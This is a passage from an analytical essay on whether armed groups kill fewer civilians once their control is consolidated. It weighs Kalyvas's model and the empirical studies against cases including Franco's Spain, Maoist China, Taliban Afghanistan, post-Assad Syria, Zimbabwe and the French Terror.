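Balcells found broadly the same pattern in Côte d'Ivoire's recent civil war, which was fought along ethnic rather than ideological lines. *Dynamics of Violence in Conventional Civil Wars*, a summary for the Guggenheim Foundation, reports that face-to-face killing there also increased as rival groups approached parity.

### Groups that are losing ground

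An armed group that mostly controls a district may be gaining control or losing it. Kalyvas's model treats both cases alike, but several researchers think the direction matters. Kalyvas reports that Jennifer Ziemke, using detailed data from Angola, argues that groups abuse civilians more as they lose control, because they are trying to prevent mass defection through fear. Kalyvas made a similar observation about massacres in Algeria.

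In a related argument about resources, Claire Metelits claims that insurgents treat civilians fairly well while they are the only group living off a district, but become more coercive when a competitor appears. Her evidence is weaker than Ziemke's because it relies more on anecdotes than on systematic data.

Eck and Hultman think losing rebels kill civilians for a different reason. The government gets blamed for failing to protect the victims, which hurts it and so strengthens the rebels' bargaining position. Both explanations predict more killing where rebels are retreating, so we can't tell from that pattern alone which is right.

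Part of this pattern follows from Kalyvas's unmodified model. In the numerical illustration, a group whose control slips from full to 0.75 goes from killing nobody to killing at the maximum rate. If its control falls further, the model predicts less selective killing but more indiscriminate killing. The model would need another factor, such as panic about mass defection, only if selective killing kept rising as control continued to fall.

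All these accounts suggest that a group that has stopped killing may start again if its control weakens. A winner's apparent restraint while it is gaining control does not show how it would behave if it were losing control.

### Can a comparison of places show how one place will change?

Most of these studies compare places with different levels of control rather than following the same place over time. They support the claim that violence declines after consolidation only if places under full control have little violence because of that control, which is hard to establish.

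A hypothetical armed group has partial control of 50 villages and full control of another 50. Each year it kills four people in each partly controlled village and nobody in the fully controlled ones. Each partly controlled village still has 12 living suspects, or 600 in all. The table gives three possible reasons why there are no killings in the fully controlled villages, and what each would imply if the group took full control of the others.

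| Why the fully controlled villages are quiet | What happens as the group completes its control of the others |
|---|---|
| People who used to help the rival have given up | Killing stops, and most of the 600 suspects survive |
| The group has already killed or driven out everyone it suspected | Killing stops only when all 600 are dead or gone |
| These villages supported the group from the start, so it never had suspects there | The comparison gives no guidance, because no village with suspects has yet come under full control |

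A researcher who counted deaths in a single year would get the same number in all three cases, but could distinguish them by what happened later. If refugees came home, for example, the peace would probably last where people had given up, but killing would start again where the group had driven out its suspects.

There is evidence that all three happen. Kalyvas's model relies on the first, and To Van Xiem's surrender is an example of it. Flight clearly matters too. In Catalonia, Balcells found that, other things being equal, the left killed about a third fewer people in counties bordering France than elsewhere, and the right about 40 percent fewer. She attributes this to the chance of escape, so the lower figures don't show that the killers were more restrained there.

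Villages can also differ from the start, or an early event can have a lasting effect on them. The left killed fewer people in Bellver than in Puigcerdà, although the same militia patrolled both. In the Argolid, some villages that got through a dangerous moment without violence stayed peaceful afterwards, even when the model predicted killing.

Violence also changes control, which makes cause and effect harder to separate. In *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) applied several statistical methods to data on Vietnamese hamlets at several points in time, and found that bombing civilians systematically shifted control towards the Vietcong. So when a comparison shows the heaviest bombing in hamlets under full Vietcong control, the bombing may have partly caused that control.

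Selective killing could have a similar effect in the other direction. If the Vietcong gained full control of a hamlet by killing the government's informers there, the hamlet would then count as quiet and under full control. It would in fact be quiet, but as a result of the earlier killings.

The best design would follow the same villages as control grew and count the suspects still alive and present as well as the dead. The studies of Catalonia and Barrancabermeja cover changes over time, but in both places power passed from one side to the other, which isn't the same as one side's control becoming more complete.

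*Political Openness and Armed Conflict* (Galindo-Silva 2020) comes closer to an experiment. Colombian law sets the size of a municipal council by population, so a municipality just above a threshold gets two more seats than an otherwise similar one just below it. The extra seats made a party with links to the paramilitaries 28.6 percentage points more likely to win at least one council seat, and lowered the chance of a conflict-related killing during the council's term by 4.6 percentage points. That is a large drop, since only 14 percent of all council terms in the sample had such a killing.

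Most of the reduction was in attacks that killed four people or fewer, and massacres barely declined. Where the paramilitaries had no representation, larger councils made no clear difference. Galindo-Silva concludes that representation in local government gave the paramilitaries more control, which led to less selective killing, as Kalyvas predicts.

The design is much better than a simple comparison of places. However, killings by left-wing guerrillas, the paramilitaries' enemies, fell the most. The study is therefore good evidence that a stronger group can deter its rival from killing, but weaker evidence that the stronger group itself becomes less violent. Galindo-Silva also infers control from council seats rather than measuring it directly.

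More detailed data don't necessarily solve the problem. Perdomo-Londoño, Sosa and Camargo-Díaz (2025), in *Network Dynamics in the Colombian Armed Conflict*, mapped the municipalities where units of the FARC, Colombia's largest guerrilla group, and of the paramilitaries were active between 1980 and 2007. When a few groups dominated, the map had a clear centre and periphery. When the conflict was widespread, the groups' areas overlapped in complicated ways. This appears to support Kalyvas, because the groups' areas overlapped in 2000 and 2001, when the conflict peaked.

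But Perdomo-Londoño and colleagues built the map from records of violence against civilians, linking a group to a municipality if it had killed, kidnapped, forcibly recruited or otherwise victimised people there. The map therefore can't be used to test independently whether control reduces violence. If the FARC had ruled a municipality for years without any recorded violence, the map would not show that it had been there, and a test of full control needs to include such municipalities. Perdomo-Londoño and colleagues could also attribute only 85,166 of the 318,826 recorded victims, or about 27 percent, to particular armed units.

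## What happens to killing after one side wins?

Victory is a more direct test of whether control reduces killing than a comparison of villages, because one side gains a whole country within a short time. Researchers who compare countries have found that mass killing is more likely after an outright victory than after a negotiated peace. In most of the cases below, the winners did much of their killing early and far less later. Zimbabwe is an exception, since its worst massacres began three years after the victors took office. In Spain and China, executions fell after the leaders took decisions about them away from local courts and officials.

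### Is killing likelier after victory than after a settlement?

Victory has an advantage over a settlement because it destroys the loser's army, while a settlement leaves both sides able to fight again. Licklider (1995), in *The Consequences of Negotiated Settlements in Civil Wars, 1945–1993*, used 91 civil wars to test whether peace lasts longer after a victory. Victories were less likely than settlements to break down, but only in wars over identity, such as those between ethnic or religious groups. In those same wars, genocide was more likely after a victory than after a settlement, so outsiders who want to limit the violence have to weigh the risk of renewed war against the risk of genocide.

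Uzonyi (2015), in *Civil War Victory and the Onset of Genocide and Politicide*, examined all post-civil-war periods between 1955 and 2009 and also found more mass killing after clear victories. Uzonyi argues that the winners kill because they can hunt down dissidents without fearing armed resistance. They are also more likely to commit politicide, the destruction of a group for its politics, than genocide, because their political enemies are spread across many ethnic communities.

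Neither result proves that winning causes the killing. A government that intends to wipe out its enemies has little interest in a settlement, and enemies who expect a massacre have strong reason to fight to the end. Some wars may end in victory rather than a settlement because one side already intended mass killing.

Studies that rely on political scientist Barbara Harff's list of genocides and politicides, as Licklider's does, can miss a short burst of revenge after a victory. Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, sets no minimum number of deaths and includes the killing of about 900 Baha'is in Iran, but she counts only sustained policies intended to destroy a group in whole or in part. A week of reprisals would not qualify even if it killed thousands of people.

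Harff's study compares 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, of which 35 led to genocide or politicide. Nearly all the episodes on her list began during or just after an upheaval of this kind. She estimates the risk from six factors: the scale of earlier upheaval, an earlier genocide, an ideology that excludes some group, autocracy, a ruling elite drawn from an ethnic minority, and low foreign trade. A country in upheaval with none of these had a risk of about 3 percent. Autocracy alone raised it to about 9 percent, and all six together raised it to about 90 percent. Her model doesn't include how the war ended, so it can't be used to judge whether victory itself is dangerous.

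The model is also a rough guide. It identified 26 of the 35 upheavals that led to mass killing but wrongly flagged 25 of the other 91, so only about half of its warnings were right. With more than ten further years of data, Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, found that the model gave no usable forecast without adjustment. Hazlett also questioned two of its warning signs, an earlier genocide and the ethnic character of the ruling elite. Harff had taken the link with earlier genocide as evidence that elites and security forces get used to mass killing.

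Her list includes killing both before and after victory. In Algeria, between 9,000 and 30,000 people were killed from July to December 1962, the first six months of independence. Most were Algerians who had served with the French and whom the French army had just stopped protecting. In Sri Lanka, the government sent death squads against the JVP, a Marxist movement that was close to winning. They killed young men across the poor rural areas where it had support. The killing had stopped by January 1990, once the JVP's leader was dead, its hierarchy was gone and its supporters were too frightened to act.

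The Sri Lankan sequence may be the more common one. Hoeffler (2016), in *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities*, reviewed the large statistical studies and concluded that the overwhelming majority of mass atrocities happen during civil wars. Victory can still be more dangerous than a settlement, but only a minority of the killing happens after the war ends.

Uzonyi and Hanania studied all civil wars between 1946 and 2006 to see how mass killing affects the peace that follows. According to their summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A Time to Kill, A Time to Heal*, government mass killing during a war makes the later peace last longer because it leaves the opposition less able to fight again. Killing that begins after the war brings fighting back sooner because it creates new grievances without weakening the opposition.

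Toft, in *Ending Civil Wars*, found that war returned after 12 percent of victories (10 of 81) and 22 percent of negotiated settlements (5 of 23) between 1940 and 2000. This seems to conflict with the findings that victors do more killing and that killing after a war brings war back, which together would make victories less stable than settlements. An invented example shows how all three findings can be true.

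| How 100 wars ended | Mass killing followed | War returned after mass killing | War returned without mass killing | War returned in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victory | 20 | 5 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 13 |
| Settlement | 5 | 2 of 5 | 20 of 95 | 22 |

Mass killing makes a new war more likely in both rows, and it follows victory four times as often. Victories still last longer overall because a beaten army usually can't fight again, whatever the winners do.

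Toft also found that rebel victories were especially stable, with war returning after only 2 of 33, compared with 8 of 48 government victories. Two more returns to war would have doubled the rebels' rate, so the gap could easily be partly chance. These figures also don't show whether people were safe after the war, because Toft counts a conflict as a civil war only if the stronger side suffers at least 5 percent of the deaths. A massacre of unarmed losers would therefore not count as a return to war.

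Cause and effect are also uncertain in Uzonyi and Hanania's study. A government may start killing because it sees its old enemies regrouping, and the war may then return because of the regrouping rather than the killing. Uzonyi and Hanania adjusted for the circumstances in which governments are more likely to kill, but the adjustment is only as good as the measurements behind it, and a government's private fears are hard to measure.

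Their finding also doesn't mean that mass killing wins wars. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Counterguerrilla Mass Killing*, Pischedda asks whether mass killing was part of the reason the Sudanese government failed to defeat the southern rebels. After about twenty years of war and two million deaths, the government had to sign a settlement that gave the south a large share of power and resources.

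### Spain after 1939

When Franco won the Spanish Civil War on 1 April 1939, the Republican army had collapsed and nobody on his own side could remove him. He had consolidated both territory and rule, but this security did not end the executions. His military courts tried defeated Republicans in enormous numbers, usually for "military rebellion", although his own side had rebelled. Historians' estimates of the executions after the war range from about 20,000 to about 50,000, most of them in the first few years.

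Historians have had to reconstruct these deaths locally, so there is no agreed national figure for each year. Madrid city council's *Listado de personas ejecutadas durante la posguerra (1939-1944)* names the people executed in the capital, nearly all of them shot by firing squads near the city's eastern cemetery.

The scale of Franco's repression was unusual even among the dictatorships of southern Europe. *A Spanish Genocide*, an article on the repression, notes that Portugal's dictatorship convicted 18,714 people of political offences between 1932 and 1948, and that Fascist Italy's special courts passed 3,596 sentences between 1927 and 1939. These figures cover convictions of all kinds, so they can't be compared directly with Spanish executions. Still, neither regime had come to power by winning a long civil war, and neither treated so many of its citizens as a defeated enemy. Even Heinrich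 Himmler, the head of the SS, apparently advised Franco on a visit in October 1940 to win the workers over rather than punish them, but Franco ruled out reconciliation.

The executions fell for rather bureaucratic reasons. According to ihr.world's *Summary Military Proceedings*, a guide to the military courts, no death sentence could be carried out until the regional military commander or Franco had signed his approval. In January 1940, the higher military authorities also ended the tribunals' freedom to decide sentences. Part of the reason was that the regime had arrested more people than its prisons could hold. A series of parole decrees followed.

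In Spain, imprisonment and executions were both very high just after the victory, and both then fell. By the official count, the country held about 270,000 prisoners at the start of 1940, about 125,000 three years later and about 54,000 at the start of 1945. If prison had simply replaced execution, the number of prisoners should have risen as executions declined. Many people did go to prison instead of being executed, though, because only a minority of the military cases ended in execution and the authorities commuted many death sentences.

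Foreign pressure doesn't explain the start of the decline either. The decline was well under way before the Allies won the Second World War, and in 1940 and 1941 Germany, which had backed Franco, seemed to be winning.

The decline was uneven. In the later 1940s, the Civil Guard fought small bands of anti-Franco guerrillas in the mountains and shot suspected helpers without trial, often claiming that they had tried to escape. These deaths don't appear in the count of court-ordered executions. By the 1950s, however, the decline was clear. WordDisk's *Francoist Spain*, a copy of a Wikipedia article and so a weak source, gives 67 executions for that decade and six for the 1960s, some of them for ordinary crimes.

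Spain therefore supports a limited version of the claim that killing declines after consolidation. Franco killed far fewer people once he had been secure for several years, but he did some of his heaviest killing when he was already secure.

### China, 1947–1953

The Chinese Communists began killing landlords before they had won. As they captured territory from the Nationalist government, their work teams divided villagers into classes and held public "struggle meetings" against the supposed exploiters, and some of these ended in mob killings. Tufts University's *China* covers the violence from 1947 to 1953 and cites estimates of 1.5 to 2 million deaths in the land reform campaign up to 1952.

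The second wave came after the victory, when the party turned to a Campaign to Suppress Counterrevolutionaries in December 1950, a little over a year after the founding of the People's Republic. Mao set each province a quota of people to kill, based on guesses about how many enemies lived there. Local officials often exceeded the quotas, partly because the campaign let them get rid of potential political rivals.

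By mid-April 1951, provincial officials feared that the killing would drive people into guerrilla resistance, as it had during land reform, and tried to suspend it. Lower-level officials responded by rushing to kill as many people as they could before the order to stop arrived. In May, an alarmed Mao called a national security conference, which set specific criteria for executions, and officials now needed approval from higher up. Executions flared up occasionally until mid-1952, but the most intense killing ended within about half a year of its start.

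Nobody knows how many people died in this campaign. A senior official put the number at 2 million in 1952, a deputy minister of public security reported in January 1954 that the state had killed 712,000 people, and a party congress in 1956 gave a figure of 800,000. Estimates for this campaign and land reform together run from one million to five million. A precise yearly series would therefore be misleading, but the sources broadly agree on the timing.

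The party then relied more on punishments other than execution. Its campaigns of 1951 and 1952 against corrupt officials and private businessmen used public criticism, dismissal, internal exile and long prison terms, and seem to have killed relatively few people. Later in the decade, it mostly sent dissenters to labour camps. Unlike in Spain, detention largely replaced execution, so Chinese politics became less deadly for a time. But the camps still held people who had only criticised the party. In 1957, Mao invited criticism and then had more than 300,000 people punished for giving it.

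Tufts University attributes the decline mainly to the regime's judgement that it had established enough control, which fits the expectation that killing falls after consolidation. Two other explanations also fit the timing. Land reform ended because the work teams had been through every village, so the killing of landlords stopped partly because none were left to purge. And Mao may have objected less to the number of deaths than to local officials deciding on them.

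The Korean War, which China entered in late 1950, probably made Chinese leaders more fearful of enemies at home. But they curbed the executions in May 1951, two years before the war ended, so the end of the foreign danger can't explain the decline in killing. Political killing returned on a large scale in the Cultural Revolution of the 1960s.

### Afghanistan since 2021 and Syria since 2024

After fighting the US-backed Afghan government for twenty years, the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021 and declared an amnesty for everyone who had served that government. Deaths from the war then fell steeply. The UN mission in Afghanistan counted 1,659 civilians killed in the first half of 2021, or about 277 a month. From the takeover to the end of May 2023 it counted 1,095, or about 51 a month. Most of those 1,095 people died in bombings, many of which the Afghan branch of Islamic State claimed.

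Reprisals by the victors should be counted separately. In August 2023, the UN mission reported at least 218 unlawful killings of former officials, soldiers and police between the takeover and the end of June 2023. Almost half came in the first four months, or roughly 25 a month. The mission recorded 70 in 2022, or about six a month. It also documented more than 424 arbitrary arrests and more than 144 cases of torture or ill-treatment.

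These are minimum figures, since families had good reason not to complain to foreigners about the new rulers. But the decline was real unless people became much less willing to report killings after the first few months. The mission was still recording killings of former soldiers and officials in 2025.

In Syria, an alliance led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham overthrew President Bashar al-Assad on 8 December 2024. The worst reprisals came three months later, after gunmen loyal to Assad attacked the new government's forces on 6 March 2025. The attack took place on the Mediterranean coast, home to many of Syria's Alawites, Assad's religious minority. Government units, allied factions and armed civilians then moved through Alawite towns and villages, killing residents and looting houses. In some places they asked men whether they were Alawite before taking them away and shooting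 them. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria reported that about 1,400 people, mainly civilians, were killed, most of them within a few days.

In July 2025, fighting broke out in the southern province of Sweida between Bedouin and Druze, another religious minority. The government sent in troops, and some of them joined in killing Druze civilians. Druze fighters also killed Bedouin civilians. UN human rights experts said in August that about 1,000 people had reportedly died, including at least 539 identified Druze civilians.

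Whether Syria became safer after Assad fell depends on which earlier period is compared with 2025. The UN human rights office estimated that the war killed 306,887 civilians in its first ten years, or about 30,000 a year, and the toll of 2025 looks low next to that average. But the war had become much less deadly long before Assad fell. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group, counted about 1,000 civilian deaths in 2023, the last full calendar year of his rule. More civilians may have died in a few days on the coast in 2025 than in all of 2023, although the two counts used different methods and both are incomplete.

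Syria's new rulers had also not yet consolidated control of the country. Kurdish-led forces held the northeast in 2025, Druze militias held much of Sweida, and the attack of 6 March showed that Assad's supporters could still fight. The killings are evidence of what can happen between victory and consolidation, not of what this government would do with full control.

### Why the early period is so dangerous

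After a victory, the winners can go to the homes of people whom a front line or a rival army used to protect. Kalyvas's model suggests that during the war, the winners often don't know these people's names. This new access would cause a burst of killing even if the winners were no more willing to kill than before, and the burst would end as their targets died, fled or went to prison.

Captured records make it easier for the winning side to find its former opponents. Franco's forces seized the papers of Republican parties, unions and town councils as they advanced, and clerks in Salamanca turned them into an index of about three million cards, which the courts used to identify suspects. The Taliban inherited payroll and biometric databases with the names of hundreds of thousands of former soldiers and police. It isn't clear how often they used these to find people to kill, since in many districts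 neighbours already knew who had served.

Disarmament takes away the losers' means of retaliation. Uzonyi's argument depends on this point, which also helps explain why defeated fighters so often hide their weapons. Hiding them is dangerous too, because the winners may take a hidden arsenal as proof of a plot.

Revenge is strongest soon after a war. Balcells found that in Catalonia, Franco's side killed more people where the left had killed more. On the Syrian coast, many killers blamed Alawites as a group for what Assad's government had done, although many victims had no part in it. But revenge can't be the main reason for a campaign like the Chinese one, in which the head of state set a quota for each province.

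Weak command over the victorious fighters matters most where several groups won together. In *Rethinking rebel victory in civil war*, Wedgwood Young and Florea (2025) argue that rebel victories differ greatly, and that instability afterwards depends on how much of a threat the defeated regime still poses, how far outsiders made the victory possible, and how divided the rebels are. Syria's new army, for example, consisted largely of factions that had recently answered to their own commanders. The Commission of Inquiry found no evidence that the government had planned or ordered the killings on the coast.

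Leaders may also benefit from appearing unable to control their fighters. If fighters kill against orders, leaders would be expected to punish them, and the killing should fall as leaders gain control. If leaders quietly approve of the killing, more control will not reduce it. The evidence on the Taliban is mixed. Killings became rarer after the amnesty, which suggests that the leadership had some effect, but the UN mission found little sign that the killers were punished.

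### Coercion that outlasts the war

Liu (2025), in *Varieties of insecurity and rebel–civilian ties across time*, reports that 15 of 20 rebel movements that won power in sub-Saharan Africa faced armed rivals within two years. Her main case is Zimbabwe, where ZANU and ZAPU had both fought the white-minority government of what was then Rhodesia. ZANU's party, ZANU-PF, won the first election in 1980. Neither movement trusted the other enough to disarm fully. Observers thought that over a quarter of ZANU's fighters never went to the demobilisation camps and that young civilian helpers went in their place.

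In 1981, ZAPU soldiers in the new national army rose up at a barracks, and in 1982 the government found a large store of weapons on ZAPU-owned farms. ZANU-PF expelled ZAPU politicians from the government, and some ZAPU veterans deserted and began a small guerrilla campaign in the western provinces of Matabeleland. Between 1983 and 1986, the army's Fifth Brigade killed an estimated 20,000 civilians there. The soldiers treated people as guerrilla supporters simply because they shared the guerrillas' ethnicity.

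The threat was real, but the response was far out of proportion to it. By Kalyvas's reasoning, killing on this scale in a civil war tends to drive civilians to the other side. But here the other side was far too weak to protect anyone, and ZAPU agreed to merge with the ruling party in 1987.

The government did not treat the whole country this way. In *Control, Coercion, and Cooptation*, Liu (2022) argues that victorious rebels use force in their rivals' strongholds, rely on existing supporters in their own, and send loyal officials to oversee development in areas that are neither side's stronghold. A review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) suggests that Liu's work on Africa could also help explain what happens in Afghanistan and Syria. The Syrian killings broadly fit this pattern, since the new rulers had governed the northwestern province of Idlib for years but had few supporters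 among the Alawites of the coast or the Druze of Sweida.

People in the victors' own strongholds are safer from massacre but still face coercion. During the war, ZANU recruited youths known as *mujibas* to carry messages and watch who came and went. It set up village committees to collect supplies and made whole villages attend all-night political meetings, where the mujibas pointed out suspected "sellouts" for punishment. After the war, the party kept using these networks, first to organise schools and health care and later to pressure voters into supporting it.

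Liu's *Coercive Legacies* gives two reasons why habits of coercion last. Both the people who use coercion and the people subjected to it come to accept it as a normal part of politics, and the organisations that carried it out survive under the new government. In Burundi, for example, young men who had been lookouts and messengers for the rebels became the Imbonerakure, a youth group implicated in violence on behalf of the ruling party.

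Liu tested the argument in Zimbabwe by combining records of the districts ZANU had controlled during the war with opinion surveys taken decades later. People in the old strongholds reported more political intimidation, and they were more likely to visibly support the ruling party and less likely to protest. Liu's evidence suggests that fear explains this behavior better than ethnic loyalty or real enthusiasm does.

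ZANU might have gained control in districts that were already easier to coerce. Liu therefore also used a 1975 shift in the location of ZANU's bases, which brought some districts within the fighters' reach for reasons unrelated to local politics. The results were similar. The method assumes that being close to the new bases affected later politics only through ZANU's wartime control, which is hard to prove because border districts differ from the rest of the country in other ways.

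## Did the French Terror end because the danger had passed?

In 1793 the leaders of the French Republic had neither kind of consolidation. Rebels and foreign armies held parts of the country, and factions in Paris were fighting over the government. By the summer of 1794 the Republic had beaten most of the rebels and was winning the foreign war, but executions in Paris were more frequent than ever. They fell steeply only after 27 July, when the Convention, France's elected assembly, ordered the arrest of Maximilien Robespierre, the best-known member of its ruling Committee of Public Safety.

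During the Terror, death sentences across France reached a very high peak in the winter of 1793–94 and a lower one in the summer of 1794. The winter peak passed as the civil war died down, which fits the expectation that killing declines once control is consolidated. The summer peak ended because Robespierre lost a struggle with his colleagues.

### Danger and executions, month by month

The Republic had been at war with Austria since April 1792, and by 1793 it was also fighting Prussia, Britain and Spain. *The "Inexplicable Vendée"* (Hallman 2022) recounts that the Republic began conscripting soldiers, and that in March 1793 the Vendée, a largely rural and Catholic part of western France, revolted. That month the Convention set up a Revolutionary Tribunal in Paris and decreed death within 24 hours for rebels caught with weapons. Over the summer Lyon and several other cities rebelled too,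 while Austrian and Prussian troops invaded from the north.

Government forces retook Lyon on 9 October 1793, pushed back the invaders that autumn and destroyed the main Vendean army in December. The threat of a new invasion receded when the French won the battle of Fleurus, in what is now Belgium, on 26 June 1794.

*Incidence of the Terror during the French Revolution* (Greer, 1935) counts 16,594 death sentences passed by courts and special commissions between March 1793 and August 1794. *Notes sur la loi du 22 prairial an II* (De Mari, 1997) reproduces the monthly figures, which cover about 85 percent of the victims.

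| Period | Death sentences | Average per month | State of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 1793 | 232 | 116 | Revolt begins in the Vendée |
| May–August 1793 | 215 | 54 | Cities revolt and foreign armies invade |
| September–November 1793 | 742 | 247 | The Republic retakes Lyon and wins in the north |
| December 1793–January 1794 | 6,882 | 3,441 | The main Vendean army is beaten |
| February–March 1794 | 1,381 | 691 | Only the west is still in open revolt |
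| April–May 1794 | 1,879 | 940 | The west is still unsettled |
| June–July 1794 | 2,554 | 1,277 | Victory at Fleurus |
| August 1794 | 110 | 110 | Robespierre is dead |

The months when the Republic was in most danger were among the least deadly. *Rivoluzione Francese e Terrore* (Cralli, 2011), a thesis on the historians' debate, reports that the historian François Furet emphasised this. If the Terror was an emergency defence of the Republic, it came when the emergency was already easing. Furet also argued that it couldn't have been a means of ending the civil war, because it came afterwards and prolonged the fighting.

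The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a government can't execute rebels until it captures them. In the summer of 1793 the Vendeans still had an army and rebels held Lyon. After Lyon fell, a special commission had more than 1,600 prisoners executed within weeks. As in Spain after 1939, victory gave the winners access to people whom an army had been protecting. Cralli also reports Greer's explanation that in the summer of 1793 the Convention still hoped to conciliate its opponents, a policy associated with the deputy Georges Danton.

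Access explains when the government could kill its captives, but not why it chose to. Overcrowding was part of the reason in the west. Hundreds of Vendeans surrendered that winter hoping for an amnesty, and when the authorities ran out of prison space, they shot many of them without trial. But overcrowding alone can't explain the killings, since the government could have released prisoners instead.

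Death sentences fell from 3,517 in January 1794 to 589 in March. Most of the revolts were over by then, so the decline is consistent with the idea that violence falls once control is consolidated. A simpler possible explanation is that the courts had already dealt with most of the prisoners taken in the autumn and winter. When sentences rose again in April, more than half of the condemned were in the west, where the revolt had not ended.

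### Where the courts passed death sentences

The geography of the Terror supports the view that it was a response to real opposition. Most of the regional totals given by Cralli appear below, with the average per department, the administrative unit into which the Revolution had divided France.

| Region | Departments | Death sentences | Average per department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 2,639 | 2,639 |
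| West, including the Vendée | 13 | 8,674 | 667 |
| South-east, including Lyon | 13 | 3,258 | 251 |
| Northern frontier | 3 | 551 | 184 |
| South-west | 10 | 476 | 48 |
| South | 9 | 434 | 48 |
| Eastern frontier | 13 | 243 | 19 |
| Centre | 13 | 124 | 10 |
| Around Paris, without the capital | 6 | 27 | 5 |

The west and south-east, where the civil war was fought, account for 72 percent of the death sentences. The northern frontier with Austrian-held territory also had many more than the quiet centre, but the less threatened eastern frontier had only a few more. Six departments had none.

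The charges support the same conclusion. Greer could identify them for 87 percent of the victims, and 72 percent of those charges were for sedition, which mainly meant taking part in a revolt or resisting conscription. He concluded that the Terror was a political weapon aimed at people who had resisted the Revolution or spoken against it. In the quiet departments, the courts mostly condemned returned émigrés, priests who had refused an oath to the new constitution, and forgers.

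This evidence is good for the civil-war regions, where many of the condemned had been captured with weapons. It is weaker for Paris, where the most common types of charge were counter-revolutionary opinions (37 percent) and conspiracy (25 percent). Charges record what prosecutors alleged, and the court would have registered an invented conspiracy the same way as a real one.

Even in the provinces, the level of opposition does not fully explain the number of death sentences. The Ardèche, in the south, had serious royalist unrest but only 20 death sentences, which Greer attributed to weak or moderate officials. The Côte-d'Or had 28, although it was loyal to the Jacobins, the radical republicans who dominated the government. The historian Timothy Tackett likewise stresses the attitudes of the deputies the Convention sent to enforce its policy, some of whom were far less aggressive than others.

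Many more people died than the courts condemned. *Contabilità numerica delle vittime e recenti definizioni del Terrore*, a collection of extracts from historians of the Terror, gives Greer's estimates of 10,000 to 12,000 people killed without trial and 35,000 to 40,000 deaths in all, including deaths in prison. Even the larger figure excludes most of the dead of the Vendée. The historian Jacques Hussenet and his team estimate that about 170,000 inhabitants of the region and some 30,000 Republican soldiers died, though these numbers include people killed in battle.

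The omissions affect the apparent timing of the killing as well as the total. World History Encyclopedia's *Reign of Terror* dates the mass drownings of prisoners at Nantes to between November 1793 and February 1794. It dates the "infernal columns", troops who burned and killed across the Vendée after the main rebel army had been beaten, to between January and March 1794. Adding these deaths would make the winter peak much higher and the summer peak smaller by comparison. The columns also attacked people for where they lived. By Kalyvas's reasoning, this should have driven survivors back to the rebels, and the war in the west did drag on.

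Adjusting Greer's regional totals for population probably wouldn't change the main comparison, though Kalyvas criticised Greer for not doing so. The average western department had about 70 times as many death sentences as the average central one, and differences in population were far smaller. The adjustment would be misleading for Paris, because most of the people its tribunal condemned came from the provinces.

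Greer estimated that France had 400,000 nobles and 20 million peasants, which means a noble was about 15 times as likely as a peasant to be sentenced to death. Peasants still made up a larger share of the victims, 28 percent compared with about 8 percent for nobles, because there were so many more of them.

### Why did executions rise in Paris?

Executions in Paris didn't rise and fall with the civil war. An 1892 newspaper article in the Papers Past archive gives the number of executions for each month of the revolutionary calendar, and its totals closely match what is known of the Revolutionary Tribunal's trials and acquittals.

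| Month | Dates in 1794 | Executions in Paris | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germinal | 21 March–19 April | 153 | 5 |
| Floréal | 20 April–19 May | 354 | 12 |
| Prairial | 20 May–18 June | 503 | 17 |
| Messidor | 19 June–18 July | 796 | 27 |
| Thermidor, first nine days | 19–27 July | 342 | 38 |

Many historians date the change to the law of 22 Prairial (10 June 1794). The law abolished defence counsel, let the prosecutor decide whether to call witnesses, and made death the only penalty. CHNM's *The Law of 22 Prairial Year II (10 June 1794)*, an English translation with a short introduction, notes that the law made virtually any criticism of the government a crime. The tribunal passed 1,251 death sentences in its first 14 months and 1,376 in roughly the six weeks after the law.

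De Mari doubts that the law was a turning point, because the rise had begun earlier. The tribunal tried 218 people in Germinal and 525 in Floréal, before the law existed, then 680 in Prairial and 1,005 in Messidor. The share acquitted fell from 30 percent in Floréal to 20 percent in Messidor. If the judges had still acquitted 30 percent in Messidor, they would have passed about 700 death sentences instead of about 800. So roughly three-quarters of the increase in death sentences since Floréal came from trying more people and a quarter from harsher verdicts, although the law's shortened procedure must have helped the tribunal try so many people.

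Some of those extra defendants came from the provinces. In April 1794 the Convention ordered that political suspects be sent to Paris for trial, and in May it closed most of the provincial revolutionary courts. The Committee of Public Safety wanted to regain control of local judges who had been inventing offences, penalties and procedures. In Spain and China, executions fell after leaders took such decisions away from local officials. Centralisation also reduced executions across most of France. Outside Paris, courts passed about 6,700 death sentences in December and January but only about 1,000 in June and July.

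But a transfer of cases can't explain the whole rise in Paris, because the national total also rose, from 780 death sentences in May to 1,397 in July. Moving trials alone would have left that total unchanged.

Historians who explain the Terror by circumstances reply that the Republic's leaders still felt in danger. At the end of May, would-be assassins had targeted Robespierre and his colleague Jean-Marie Collot d'Herbois. The Prairial law also came 16 days before Fleurus, when the outcome of the campaign was uncertain. This helps to explain why the Convention passed the law, but it does much less to explain why daily executions kept rising for a month after the victory. Paris was holding more than 8,000 suspects by then, and the authorities invented prison plots so that they could execute more of them.

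Furet and his colleague Mona Ozouf emphasized ideology instead. By their account, the revolutionaries had believed since 1789 that aristocrats were secretly conspiring and that politics could remake human beings. In the spring of 1794 the defenders of the Terror stopped presenting it as a way to win the war and began to speak of regenerating the people. Georges Couthon, who introduced the Prairial law, told the Convention that the aim was less to punish the country's enemies than to annihilate them. This is close to Arendt's idea of a terror that can continue without opponents.

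Ideology could explain why victory did not stop the killing. It explains the scale of the killing less well, because much the same beliefs were circulating in August 1793, when courts in all of France passed 22 death sentences. The political theorist Bernard Manin also rejected the claim that the Terror was implicit in the Revolution from the start. In *Les raisons de la Terreur*, a review of Manin's last book, Simonin (2025) reports his argument that the constitution-makers of 1789 wanted to protect liberty through the separation of powers and did not believe in an all-powerful people.

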